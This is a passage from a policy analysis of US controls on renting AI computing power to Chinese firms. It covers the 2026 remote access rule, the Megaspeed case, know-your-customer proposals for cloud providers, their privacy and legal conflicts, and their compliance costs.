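Openly owned subsidiaries should be the easiest of these to catch, but until September 2025 the Entity List's restrictions covered a listed company's subsidiaries only if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had named them too. A listed company could therefore set up a new subsidiary and keep buying. BIS then extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies (BIS, *News and Updates*, 2026). That November, it suspended the change for a year under a trade truce with China, and it is unclear whether the change is back in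 force. Front companies are harder to catch because their owners on paper don't control them.

An operator that supplies a reseller can ask for the names of the reseller's clients, but then has to decide whether to believe the answer.

False identities work best for small accounts. Renting 5,000 H100s at $2 an hour each costs about $7 million a month, so a provider will want to know who is paying. A customer on that scale is more likely to use a real company that conceals its true owner than a stolen passport.

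A customer can avoid triggering a threshold, without anyone lying, by splitting its order among several operators. If a Beijing company rents 750 H100s from each of four unrelated operators, each operator supplies just under 12 million TPP, but the company gets almost four times that amount. The slow links between the four clusters would hamper a large training run unless the company used a method that tolerates them, but they would matter much less for running finished models or many small experiments.

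The rule probably doesn't apply to data centers in the United States, and it doesn't apply to foreign ones that use only Chinese chips. The Remote Access Security Act would help with American data centers, but IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an AI policy think tank, argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

A company that owns its chips has no provider to check it, so the government must rely on checks at the sale and on later inspections. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers worth billions of dollars to China. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they allegedly used false documents and a pass-through company, and set up dummy servers to mislead inspectors. If the allegations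 are true, an inspector could count the right number of machines and still miss the diversion. The case concerns hardware, not rentals.

### Chinese companies using chips in third countries

The article *Remote Access Security Act*, by the data-center services company Introl, describes two large rentals. INF Tech, a Chinese AI company, rented 2,300 Blackwell chips through a data center in Indonesia. Tencent secured contracts worth $1.2 billion for 15,000 Blackwells through the Japanese provider Datasection. US export rules did not generally control remote access at the time, as the law firm Freshfields notes, so both rentals were lawful on the reported facts. If the chips match the GB200 version, INF Tech rented about eight times the new licensing threshold and Tencent rented 50 times the threshold.

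The law is less clear for chips that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries *bought* between May 2025 and May 2026, while BIS was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from a Washington think tank critical of the policy, interprets the May 2026 guidance as a sign that American firms had sold these chips illicitly. But Al Jazeera's *US says ban on AI chip shipments applies to Chinese firms* reports Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, as saying the sales were legal because BIS had never clearly stated which rules it was enforcing. McGuire's view seems closer to how BIS behaved, since BIS let the buyers keep using the chips. However, the license requirement was still in the published regulations, so it is safer to say the rule was unenforced than that the sales were legal.

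Moving controlled chips into China without a license is illegal. The US *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) counts 17 defendants in six investigations into alleged chip smuggling under the Trump administration. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 allegedly smuggled servers. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be about 7,300 chips.

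### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips and rented out computing power. Its case could involve lawful renting, illegal diversion or both.

The best evidence of renting comes from Singapore corporate records that Bloomberg obtained and that Stanciuc describes in *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (2026). They show that Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary, signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024 and paid it up to nearly $474 million in advance that June. A person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that the agreement let Alibaba rent AI computing power and that the payment was a deposit. Customs records indicate that Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week. The New York Times separately reported that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center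 in Johor, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

If Alibaba only had remote use of chips that stayed in Malaysia, the arrangement was probably legal in 2024. The more serious allegation is that chips went to China. Senator Tom Cotton (2025) wrote to the commerce secretary about "yet another case of diversion" through shell companies and subsidiaries, and described Megaspeed as a spin-off of a cloud company owned by the Chinese government.

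No government has publicly established that any diversion took place. On November 23, 2026, BIS put Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies on the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they were or could become involved in diversion. BIS will presumptively deny licenses to supply the seven companies. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS did not say any diversion had occurred, and found no report of criminal charges against Megaspeed.

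Both companies deny wrongdoing. Alibaba told Bloomberg that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would fight the listing. Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to count its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Singapore's prime minister said police had questioned Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, and released her because they found no basis for prosecution. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that Singapore is still investigating whether Megaspeed broke Singaporean law.

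A full count by serial number, compared with Nvidia's sales records, would show whether any chips are missing. It would be more credible if officials did it, since Megaspeed is paying for the current one. A count would not identify who used the chips remotely, so investigators would also need the contracts, bills and login records.

### How much foreign computing do Chinese developers rent?

There is no good public estimate of the total. The INF Tech and Tencent deals add up to 17,300 Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 44,000 H100s if their performance matches the GB200's. That is under 3% of the computing power OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025, but the Tencent chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 77 days at 40% of peak speed.

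The true total is probably much higher, since these are only two deals that became public. Apex's deposit alone would pay for about 27,000 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each, although it doesn't show how many chips Alibaba went on to use. Actual use can also be lower than the contracted amount, because a provider may deliver late or a customer may leave chips idle.

BIS could soon have a much better figure. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold now need licenses, and their applications should state how much computing they supply. To estimate the total, BIS would also have to audit a random sample of operators that did not apply.

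### What the developers expect to lose

Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing power entirely. Reuters attributed this to unnamed people familiar with the matter, in a report The Business Times carried in November 2026. Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on and gives priority to overseas providers (Faisal, 2026, *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*).

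Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One of the people said the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. But the model was already late, partly because American developers had become better at preventing distillation, so the rule isn't the only cause of the delay. In the meantime, Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters that it says matches others three or four times the size. Better designs like this could make up for some of the lost computing power.

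Moonshot's forecast is for a complete cutoff, but the rule allows licensed rentals and small ones. Still, Moonshot would have little reason to plan for such a long delay if it thought it could easily disguise its rentals. Data-center operators in Asia also seem to expect the rule to reduce Chinese demand, since The Business Times reports that some have been approaching American clients to replace it.

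### Can BIS enforce the rule?

BIS has a small staff for this job. In 2024 it had roughly a dozen export control officers posted abroad, and only one covered Southeast Asia and Australia. Inspectors made more than 1,000 checks a year worldwide, but these covered every kind of controlled product, from aircraft parts to chemicals. Those numbers may have risen since. David Peters, who heads export enforcement at the Commerce Department, told Congress in February 2026 that the US was stepping up efforts against chip smuggling, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

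Chip rentals are harder to inspect than chip shipments. An officer can confirm that 2,000 servers are in the building, but needs customer records to learn whether a Chinese company is using them. If a foreign operator refuses to open those records, BIS's main way to put pressure on it is to threaten to block its next order of chips.

The fines have become substantial:

| Company | Penalty to BIS | What it supplied without a license | When |
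| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applied Materials | $252 million (February 2026) | Chipmaking equipment worth $126 million | 2021–2022 |
| Cadence | $95 million (July 2025) | Chip-design hardware, software and technology | Before 2025 |
| Bosch | $36 million (June 2026) | Sensors and car software worth $72 million | 2020–2024 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the Applied Materials fine as the maximum the law allows, twice the value of the goods. A penalty that large gives big companies a strong reason to check their customers. But none of the three cases involved renting, and the Applied Materials fine came roughly four years after the last shipments, far longer than the few months a developer needs to train a model.

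The Megaspeed investigation has also been slow. BIS opened it in 2024 and visited the company in June 2025, the same month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The Entity List decision followed 17 months later. The New York Times reported that Commerce halted its investigation in 2025 and handed it to the Justice Department after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators, citing the consent of senior Commerce officials. Commerce officials deny that anyone senior interfered, according to 黃 (2026), *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* ("US turns Megaspeed case into criminal investigation"). If the Times is right, more inspectors would not have solved the problem.

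### A state-backed laboratory

The remote access rule will probably slow a state-backed Chinese laboratory but not stop it. The laboratory can no longer openly rent 15,000 chips in Japan without someone getting a license, and a cluster of that size is hard to hide from the company running it. It can still rent smaller clusters, use Chinese chips, set up front companies and perhaps rent in the United States. Its government can supply money and genuine company papers, and won't help American investigators. A delay of several months per model is plausible for a developer that depends on foreign rentals as much as Moonshot does, but less plausible for one with plenty of chips at home.

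To measure the effect, analysts would need to know what share of the laboratory's computing came from foreign rentals before November 19, and how much of that rented computing the laboratory had replaced a year later. Release dates alone would be misleading, because the distillation crackdown began to take effect at about the same time.

### A criminal group that needs modest computing power

The checks in force in the United States will stop very few criminals. The remote access rule does not cover a group renting eight chips, and the 2024 cloud proposal, which would have covered it, is dormant. Providers' own checks catch some stolen cards, but a group that loses one account can open another. Universal identity checks would help more with tracing criminals afterward than with keeping them out, though a group using someone else's genuine documents might still avoid being traced.

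India offers the best chance to find out how well the checks work, because its providers have had to record every customer since 2022. Researchers could ask how often police obtained those records, how often the names in them were real, and how many cases they helped solve. Regulators elsewhere could try the fake-customer test on a random sample of all providers, not just resellers.

### An unknown developer that needs a very large cluster

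Customer checks have the most promise here, although no US rule currently uses them for this purpose. A newcomer that wants to rent 32,500 H100s for 90 days needs about $140 million and one of the few providers with that many connected chips available. The provider will almost certainly learn a good deal about the company before signing, but it has no general duty to tell the government, so officials could remain unaware of the developer.

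With a reporting duty, the government would probably hear of most such developers that rent. It could still miss one that bought its own chips, hid behind an established company's account or trained across several smaller clusters. The duty's value depends on how many customers above the threshold officials don't already know about. To find out, Commerce could use the Defense Production Act, if Congress extends it, to ask the largest American providers for a confidential list of those customers, and compare it with the developers it already knows. If the list showed no unknown developers for several years, the case for a permanent reporting duty would be much weaker.

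## Do the duties threaten privacy and trade secrets?

Most privacy objections to the 2024 cloud proposal arose because it would have covered anyone renting even a small server. A rule limited to very large customers would avoid most of those objections, but these customers have the most valuable trade secrets. A 1986 law also generally bars cloud companies from giving the US government a customer's records without a subpoena, court order or warrant, and Commerce did not explain how its proposed training reports would comply.

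### Checking everyone to find the foreigners

As i2Coalition pointed out, a provider can't be confident that a customer is American without checking that customer too. The proposal counted anyone located in the United States as a US person, and an American driver's license is fair evidence of that. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, therefore overstated the problem when it expected providers to ask for passports or green cards because foreign visitors can get American licenses. But CDT (2024) also predicted that many providers would keep copies of identity documents to satisfy auditors, and it asked Commerce to require providers to destroy them promptly.

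Stored identity documents attract thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users by attacking an outside company that handled customer support. A cloud provider's files would also contain payment details and a log of every access. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) warns that governments may want the files too.

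This risk is most serious for people who need to stay anonymous. A blogger in Tehran might rent a $5 server in Virginia to get around censorship. Under the proposal, the blogger would have had to provide a legal name and home address, and the provider might have had to close the account if it could not verify them. Anyone who pays by card has already given up some anonymity, so the rule would have most affected people who pay in cryptocurrency or through a friend. The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) also objects to the proposal on free-speech grounds.

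Americans could take that objection to court. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to name their largest donors to the state. California had rarely used the lists in investigations and had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of them online. Opponents of universal customer checks could similarly object to collecting everyone's details to catch a few people. Their case would be weaker, because providers would keep the files themselves and renting a server reveals little about a person's beliefs. The blogger in Tehran probably couldn't sue, since foreigners abroad generally have no rights under the US Constitution.

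An intrusive rule is also harder to justify if it doesn't work. A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications concluded in 2023 that identity checks were unlikely to reduce foreign hackers' abuse of American servers. i2Coalition and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) cited its report.

### What a training report gives away

A competitor that learned a startup had reserved 40,000 H100s from September to December could estimate how much computing the startup's next model would use and roughly when it would be ready. Similar information would reveal less about the largest developers, since Epoch AI already estimates their computing power. The proposal's security questions are more sensitive, because a description of how a model's weights are protected and a list of past break-ins would help a thief choose a target.

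The Commerce Department would have had to keep these reports safe, and its security record is not reassuring. In 2023, Chinese hackers broke into Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's email account. A year later, the department proposed that AI developers notify it of their training plans by email.

A cloud provider may compete with its own customers. Google and Microsoft develop models and also rent chips to other developers. They already know how many chips a rival is renting, and a duty to find out what the chips are for would give them a reason to ask much more. Resellers have a similar worry. According to i2Coalition, resellers' customer lists are commercially valuable, and a cloud company that obtained one could approach the customers directly.

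### When foreign law forbids the disclosure

Daskal (2026) explains in *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act* that American law enforcement can compel a provider covered by US law to hand over data wherever it is stored. European privacy law allows a provider to send personal data abroad in response to a foreign government's order only if an international agreement supports the order or another legal ground applies. A provider with records in Frankfurt could therefore break European law by obeying an American demand.

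The conflict is narrower for AI training than for ordinary hosting, because European privacy law protects people rather than companies. For example, a German startup's total chip-hours are not normally personal data, although its founders' home addresses are. CDT thought the proposal's two-year storage rule would also conflict with European privacy law.

Chinese law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without official approval, so a Beijing parent company might cite this as a reason not to answer questions from BIS.

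### The Stored Communications Act

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986 to protect information that people entrust to email and computing companies. It covers any company that offers the public "computer storage or processing services", a description very close to the 2024 proposal's definition of infrastructure as a service. Such a company may not give the government information about a customer unless officials use legal process, the customer consents, or a narrow exception applies, such as one for an imminent risk of death.

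*The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem* (Salgado and Litt, 2024) concluded that the Stored Communications Act appears to prohibit the reports Commerce wanted. Salgado had been Google's director of law enforcement and information security, and Litt the top lawyer for the US intelligence chief. A regulation cannot override a statute. Commerce was relying on IEEPA, an emergency powers law from the 1970s, but when two laws conflict, courts usually follow the later and more specific one, which here is the Stored Communications Act.

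Commerce could have pointed out that the Act allows disclosure under administrative subpoenas, which some agencies can issue without a judge, and that IEEPA lets the government demand records of particular transactions. A demand about one customer might therefore be legal, but it is hard to describe a standing order to report all future customers as a subpoena. Commerce could also have made providers put consent to reporting in their contracts, but a court might not accept consent that the government had required as a condition of renting a computer.

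The Act protects foreign customers as well as Americans. In *Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft* (2011), a federal appeals court applied it to the emails of an Indian citizen. But it does not restrict developers who report their own training runs, so the 2024 training-report proposal avoided the problem. It also lets a cloud company share customer records, but not customers' files, with another private company. Two providers could therefore share records about a customer who had split an order between them, but they might break the law by telling Commerce what they found.

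### Searches and the Constitution

The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches, but under the third-party doctrine it usually doesn't cover information they have given to a business. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no protected privacy interest in records the bank kept under the Bank Secrecy Act. By the same reasoning, cloud customers would have little Fourth Amendment protection for their names or payment records.

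*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the doctrine. The FBI had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records, averaging about 100 locations a day, without a warrant. The Court held that the FBI needed a warrant because the records gave a detailed picture of the suspect's life and people can hardly avoid creating them. It called the decision narrow and left *Miller* in place.

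A company's total chip-hours reveal far less about anyone's life than the phone location records in *Carpenter*, so that ruling probably doesn't protect them. The access log in the 2024 cloud proposal is a closer case, because years of internet addresses and login times could show roughly where a person had been. In *Impractical and Unconstitutional*, McCutcheon (2024) argues that the Stored Communications Act is unconstitutional after *Carpenter*.

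Providers also have rights against searches of their records. Los Angeles required hotels to record their guests' names, addresses and payment methods, and hotel owners could be jailed for refusing to show the register to any police officer who asked. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that hotels must have a chance to contest such a demand before a neutral decision-maker. The city could still require hotels to keep the register. A government could likewise require cloud companies to record their customers and use subpoenas to get the records, as long as a company could challenge a subpoena before being punished for refusing.

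Only the hotels won that right in *Patel*, so a cloud customer would depend on the provider's willingness to challenge a demand in court. The customer may never learn of the demand, because a court can order the provider to keep it secret. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that prosecutors can't decide for themselves which subpoenas to keep secret, according to *DC Circuit Strikes Down Social Media Subpoena Gag Order*. David Kris, a former assistant attorney general, has proposed that when officials can't safely tell the customer, they should tell a "data proxy" who can go to court on the customer's behalf.

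*Patel* concerns inspections, not routine reports. The nearest precedent for reports is the 1974 decision that upheld the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties. Two justices in the majority warned that extending those duties significantly would raise difficult constitutional questions.

| Information | Can the provider volunteer it to US officials? | What officials usually need to demand it | Does the customer have a constitutional claim? |
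| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names, addresses and payment details | Only with consent or under another exception | Subpoena | Probably not |
| Usage totals | Only with consent or under another exception | Subpoena for rental dates and type of service; probably a court order for detailed measurements | Probably not |
| Code, training data and model weights | Only with consent or under another exception | Warrant | Probably, if the customer is American or in the United States |

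The law protects workload content the most. The Act's wording allows officials to obtain some stored files without a warrant, but federal prosecutors have generally sought one since an appeals court ruled in 2010 that the Fourth Amendment protects stored emails. A law that made providers read customers' code on the government's behalf would be much more open to challenge than one that required them to report chip-hours.

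### What the Cloud Security Act would change

An American provider might suspect that a Singapore company renting chips in Virginia is a front for a company in Beijing. The Stored Communications Act lets the provider share records to protect its own rights or property, for example if the customer is attacking its network. That exception probably doesn't cover a suspicion about who owns a paying customer. The provider would have to wait for a subpoena, and officials may not know they have a reason to issue one.

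The Cloud Security Act would let a cloud provider report a customer to the Commerce Department. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, announced the bill on June 26, 2026. The House of Representatives' official record, *Cloud Security Act* (2026), lists it as H.R. 9546, introduced on June 30. The bill would amend the Stored Communications Act's definitions and its two lists of exceptions, one for the content of communications and one for customer records. Reporting would be voluntary, according to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), from Gottheimer's office.

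Some descriptions of H.R. 9546 are misleading. In the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026), Moolenaar says the bill will require providers to verify their users' identities, and Ripon Advance reported a similar duty. That matches a January draft, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), under which Commerce would have had to make providers verify foreign customers and tell intelligence agencies about any associated with a "specified foreign entity". But the official title of H.R. 9546 mentions only "exceptions for notifications", so a provider that never verified anyone's identity would apparently not violate it.

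The bill would amend the exceptions for content, so a provider might be able to hand over a customer's files as well as its name without a judge's approval. The January draft took its definition of a suspicious customer from a tax law that includes individual citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, unless they are also American citizens or permanent residents. If H.R. 9546 uses the same definition, providers could report dissidents from those countries. Congress could reduce the privacy risk by limiting reports to names and usage totals above a computing threshold.

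The bill went to the House Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, and as of early December there is no known vote on it. It will lapse unless Congress passes it by January 3, 2027.

### Which safeguards answer which objection

A high computing threshold would protect privacy the most. Individuals such as bloggers don't rent 32,500 H100s, so a provider would hold identity files on perhaps a few hundred companies instead of millions of people. The threshold would not protect trade secrets, and adopting it would mean giving up the proposal's original aim of catching hackers.

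Heim and colleagues prefer to leave most records with the provider until officials obtain a warrant or similar authority. This would avoid the conflict with the Stored Communications Act and give the provider a chance to object, as *Patel* requires. Hackers could still steal the records, though, and officials would get no early warning of a training run. Officials can also order a provider to preserve a customer's existing files while they seek a warrant. The American Civil Liberties Union argues that preserving the files is already a seizure, and describes a case in which investigators took nine months to follow up with a warrant.

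Limits on sharing customer files would address the fear that Commerce might pass them to immigration or intelligence agencies. Congress should put these limits in a statute, because a department can rewrite its own regulations. Even a statute may leave room for exceptions. In April 2025 the Internal Revenue Service agreed to give immigration officials some taxpayers' addresses, despite a strict law keeping tax records confidential.

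Federal law already exempts confidential business information in filings from public records requests, and an official who leaks a trade secret can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. These rules keep competitors from getting a report through a records request, but they don't protect it from hackers. Commerce could reduce that risk by limiting written reports to the size and dates of a training run and discussing security in person.

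An independent auditor could check that a provider was following the rules without giving officials a list of customers. The Stored Communications Act allows a provider to show customer records to a private auditor, and the 2024 proposal already included outside audits, as Slack, Duffy and colleagues noted in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. But the auditor's copies of those records would need protection, and an auditor paid by the provider might be reluctant to criticize it. Confidential computing may eventually let customers prove how much computing they used without showing anyone their code.

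In a letter described by SIIA (2024), several trade associations preferred the exemption for providers that actively detect abuse. Exempt providers would collect fewer identity documents but monitor customers' activity more closely. This would help dissidents who fear a leak of their documents more than it would help those who fear surveillance.

None of these measures would fully resolve a conflict with foreign law. The United States has data-sharing agreements with Britain and Australia, but they cover investigations of serious crime, not routine reports about AI training. Until wider agreements exist, an American rule could reduce the conflict by requiring from foreign companies only corporate records, usage totals, and personal details about owners who matter to the decision.

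## Who bears the cost, and does it favor large providers?

Identifying every customer, as the 2024 cloud proposal would require, would cost small hosting companies a much larger share of their revenue than it would cost large ones. The 2026 remote access rule spreads its costs differently. Its paperwork is a minor expense compared with losing a large customer or waiting months for chips, and so far the damage is most visible in Malaysia.

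### What Commerce expected the 2024 proposal to cost

The Department of Commerce (2024) estimated that the proposal would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is so wide mainly because Commerce didn't know how many companies the rule would cover. The low figure assumes 25 providers that sell directly to their customers. The high figure adds 1,812 telecommunications resellers, although Commerce conceded that most of them probably don't resell cloud services. The average cost per provider is about $11,000 at the low end and $93,000 at the high end.

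Commerce assumed that a manager could design an identification program in two weeks and check a customer in 20 minutes. It also assumed that each provider would check between 100 and 1,000 new accounts per year. The high estimate is $71.5 million a year for checking customers and $72.8 million a year for keeping the written programs up to date.

These figures cover only the working time of managers and lawyers, not software, secure storage or fees for outside identity verification. They also leave out what foreign resellers would spend on their own programs, because Commerce had no count of those resellers and was estimating the burden on American companies. Commerce estimated that reporting a training run would take an average of 20 minutes, which seems far too little for a report that had to cover four years of security incidents.

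The government's own cost was estimated at $409,200, based on two employees each spending ten hours on each of 500 filings at $102.30 an hour. Those numbers multiply to about $1 million. Commerce put no dollar value on the benefits, saying it lacked the data.

### What the industry said it would cost

i2Coalition, most of whose members are small or medium-sized companies, thought Commerce had counted the wrong industry. The census category for computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting contains more than 17,000 entities. At Commerce's own high figure of $93,000 each, they would pay about $1.6 billion a year. Many of them would probably fall outside the rule, so this is closer to a ceiling than a forecast.

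The trade group also compared Commerce's figure of $39 per check with a 2022 survey of global banks, which reported spending $500 to $4,500 on each customer review. Those reviews took 31 to 210 days, so the clients were evidently complicated. The banks' figures may be about right for a company that wants 5,000 AI chips, but they are a poor guide to the cost of checking someone who rents a server for $5 a month. Even a $39 check would take nearly eight months of revenue from that customer to cover.

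The most useful industry figure comes from one i2Coalition member, which estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of dedicated engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a program. Existing sign-up pages collect billing information, and few can accept a passport and compare it with a live photograph. By contrast, two weeks of a manager's time costs about $9,400 at the hourly rate Commerce used. The $1 million estimate comes from an opponent of the rule and has no published breakdown. But Commerce's figure includes no engineering, so the cost for a company starting from scratch is probably much closer to the industry estimate.

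Microsoft asked Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" from the proposal and to target the rest, according to *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* (Friedman, 2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called identity checks costly and burdensome, "especially to small businesses". Some large providers might have welcomed the proposal if they had seen it as a way to burden small rivals, but it would also burden large providers, which would have to check far more customers.

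### Why a fixed cost weighs more on a small provider

Some compliance costs, such as the fee for checking each passport, grow with the number of customers, but others are nearly the same for every provider. A company with 5,000 customers and one with five million both have to write a compliance program, rebuild their sign-up pages and train someone to run the checks. The larger company spreads those costs over a thousand times as many customers.

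The table below illustrates the costs with invented companies. Each spends $1 million to set up a program, spread over five years, and $100,000 a year on an employee to run it, for a fixed cost of $300,000 a year. The AI chip specialist rents out 3,000 H100s at $2 an hour each. It has few customers and reviews each as thoroughly as a bank would.

| | Small web host | AI chip specialist | Large cloud company |
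| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annual revenue | $5 million | $53 million | $5 billion |
| Fixed cost, as a share of revenue | 6% | 0.6% | 0.006% |
| New customers checked per year | 1,000 | 50 | 1,000,000 |
| Cost per check | $39 | $4,500 | $39 |
| Cost of checks, as a share of revenue | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Total, as a share of revenue | 6.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

A web host that earns a 10% profit would lose two-thirds of that profit. It could raise prices by nearly 7% to make up the loss, but the large company could break even with an increase of less than 1% and take the web host's customers. In practice, a large company's fixed costs would be higher, since it sells more products in more countries. Even if they were 20 times as high, they would come to only 0.12% of its revenue.

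Some measures could reduce the fixed cost for small providers. The 2024 proposal would have let American resellers adopt their supplier's program, although that makes a reseller more dependent on a company that may also compete with it. An outside verification service that charges per check would replace some of the engineering. Clear instructions would also help. i2Coalition complained that the proposal required providers to match their checks to the risk without defining what was enough, so a small company without lawyers would have to choose between collecting too much information and risking a fine. The group asked for safe harbors, which are specific steps that would guarantee compliance.

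A high computing threshold would protect small providers more than any of these. The web host in the table has no customer who rents 32,500 H100s, so a duty that started at 10^26 operations would cost it nothing. A provider that can host such a run earns about $570 million a year from those chips at $2 an hour, and the same $300,000 is about 0.05% of that. The price of the chips keeps small companies out of this market far more than any customer check could.

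The 2026 remote access rule, with its threshold of 758 H100s, does cover the chip specialist. A customer at that threshold pays about $13 million a year, so a $4,500 review is trivial by comparison, but turning the customer away would cost the specialist a quarter of its revenue.

### When rules help honest providers, and when they help rivals

A provider that voluntarily checks its customers can lose business to one that doesn't. Suppose an operator in Johor asks a startup in Singapore who owns it, and the startup takes its $13 million order to a neighboring data center that doesn't ask. Requiring both operators to check removes the neighbor's advantage only if someone enforces the rule. If enforcement is weak, the operator that complies pays for the checks and still loses the order.

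The checks can also create a conflict of interest when the cloud company builds AI itself. Google and Microsoft already know how many chips their rivals rent from them. If they also had to ask what those chips are for, they could take weeks to approve a competitor's order, or refuse it as too risky, and cite the law as the reason. Anthropic and OpenAI rent from several companies and could take much of their business elsewhere, but a new developer might have only one provider with enough chips available.

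Some developers would respond by renting from companies that don't train frontier models, which would benefit specialists such as CoreWeave. A law could limit what the cloud company learns by having the developer describe its model directly to the government, so that the cloud company only has to confirm the chip-hours. Congress could also bar the cloud company's AI researchers and sales staff from seeing anything collected for the check, and set a deadline for approving or refusing an order.

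### Would customers leave for foreign providers?

i2Coalition predicted that identity checks would drive customers to foreign companies, which could also charge less because they wouldn't have to pay for the checks. ITIF likewise expected the proposal to make American cloud companies less competitive, and so did CCIA (2024), a technology trade association.

The argument fits the 2024 proposal because the proposed duties depended on the provider's nationality. A designer in Lisbon who didn't want to give an American company a home address could have rented a similar server from a French one. Small customers can switch easily, and so can hackers. A developer that needs 30,000 connected AI chips has much less choice, since five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. So the prediction is most plausible for ordinary hosting and least plausible for the customers who matter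 most to AI policy. i2Coalition didn't estimate how many customers would leave, and nobody could measure it afterward because the proposal never took effect.

The 2026 rule's license requirement for serving Chinese companies depends instead on whether the operator uses American chips. A Beijing company that leaves a Singaporean operator for a Norwegian one will face the same questions, because both use American chips. It can still rent below the threshold, rent in the United States, or use chips in China. The main competitive risk is therefore to American chipmakers, because customers who can no longer rent Nvidia chips may help pay for the development of Chinese ones.

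The separate license requirement for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries favors American companies because it depends on the buyer's nationality. Suppose a Malaysian operator and an American one each order 2,000 H100s for Johor, with no Chinese customers in mind. The Malaysian operator's supplier has to wait for a license, while the American operator's supplier only has to report the transaction. If the license takes 90 days, the Malaysian operator loses about $8.6 million in rental income at $2 an hour per chip, more than eight times the disputed $1 million cost of setting up an identification program. It may also lose its customers to the American company.

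### What has happened since the rule came out

The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The figure covers less than three weeks and counts cancellations together with delays, which may end when BIS grants a license. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may start training models in China and running them abroad. The rule covers both activities, but running models can be spread across small, unconnected sites below the threshold more easily than training can.

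SemiAnalysis also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. That is equivalent to about a million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling. If the estimate is roughly right, some of the lost rental demand could move to chips that no foreign provider controls.

Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion) of investment in data centers and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that projects relying on Chinese demand are now at risk and that investors and lenders are reassessing them. In *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026), bankers said about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers had stopped. That report appeared on November 13, two days before BIS announced the rule. Lenders were already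 worried about a smuggling investigation and possible new controls, so the rule can't be the only cause.

This evidence shows business stopping rather than moving to another country. There is no public evidence from 2025 or 2026 of a particular customer or project relocating because of a customer check. Some Asian operators have been looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. If they succeed, the data centers will still get built, and the Chinese developers will bear most of the lasting loss.

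### How governments and companies have reacted

Malaysia has chosen to cooperate with the rule while asking what it means. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on November 18 that data-center operators should comply (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). The country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-center investment since 2021, and many of the data centers need a steady supply of American chips.

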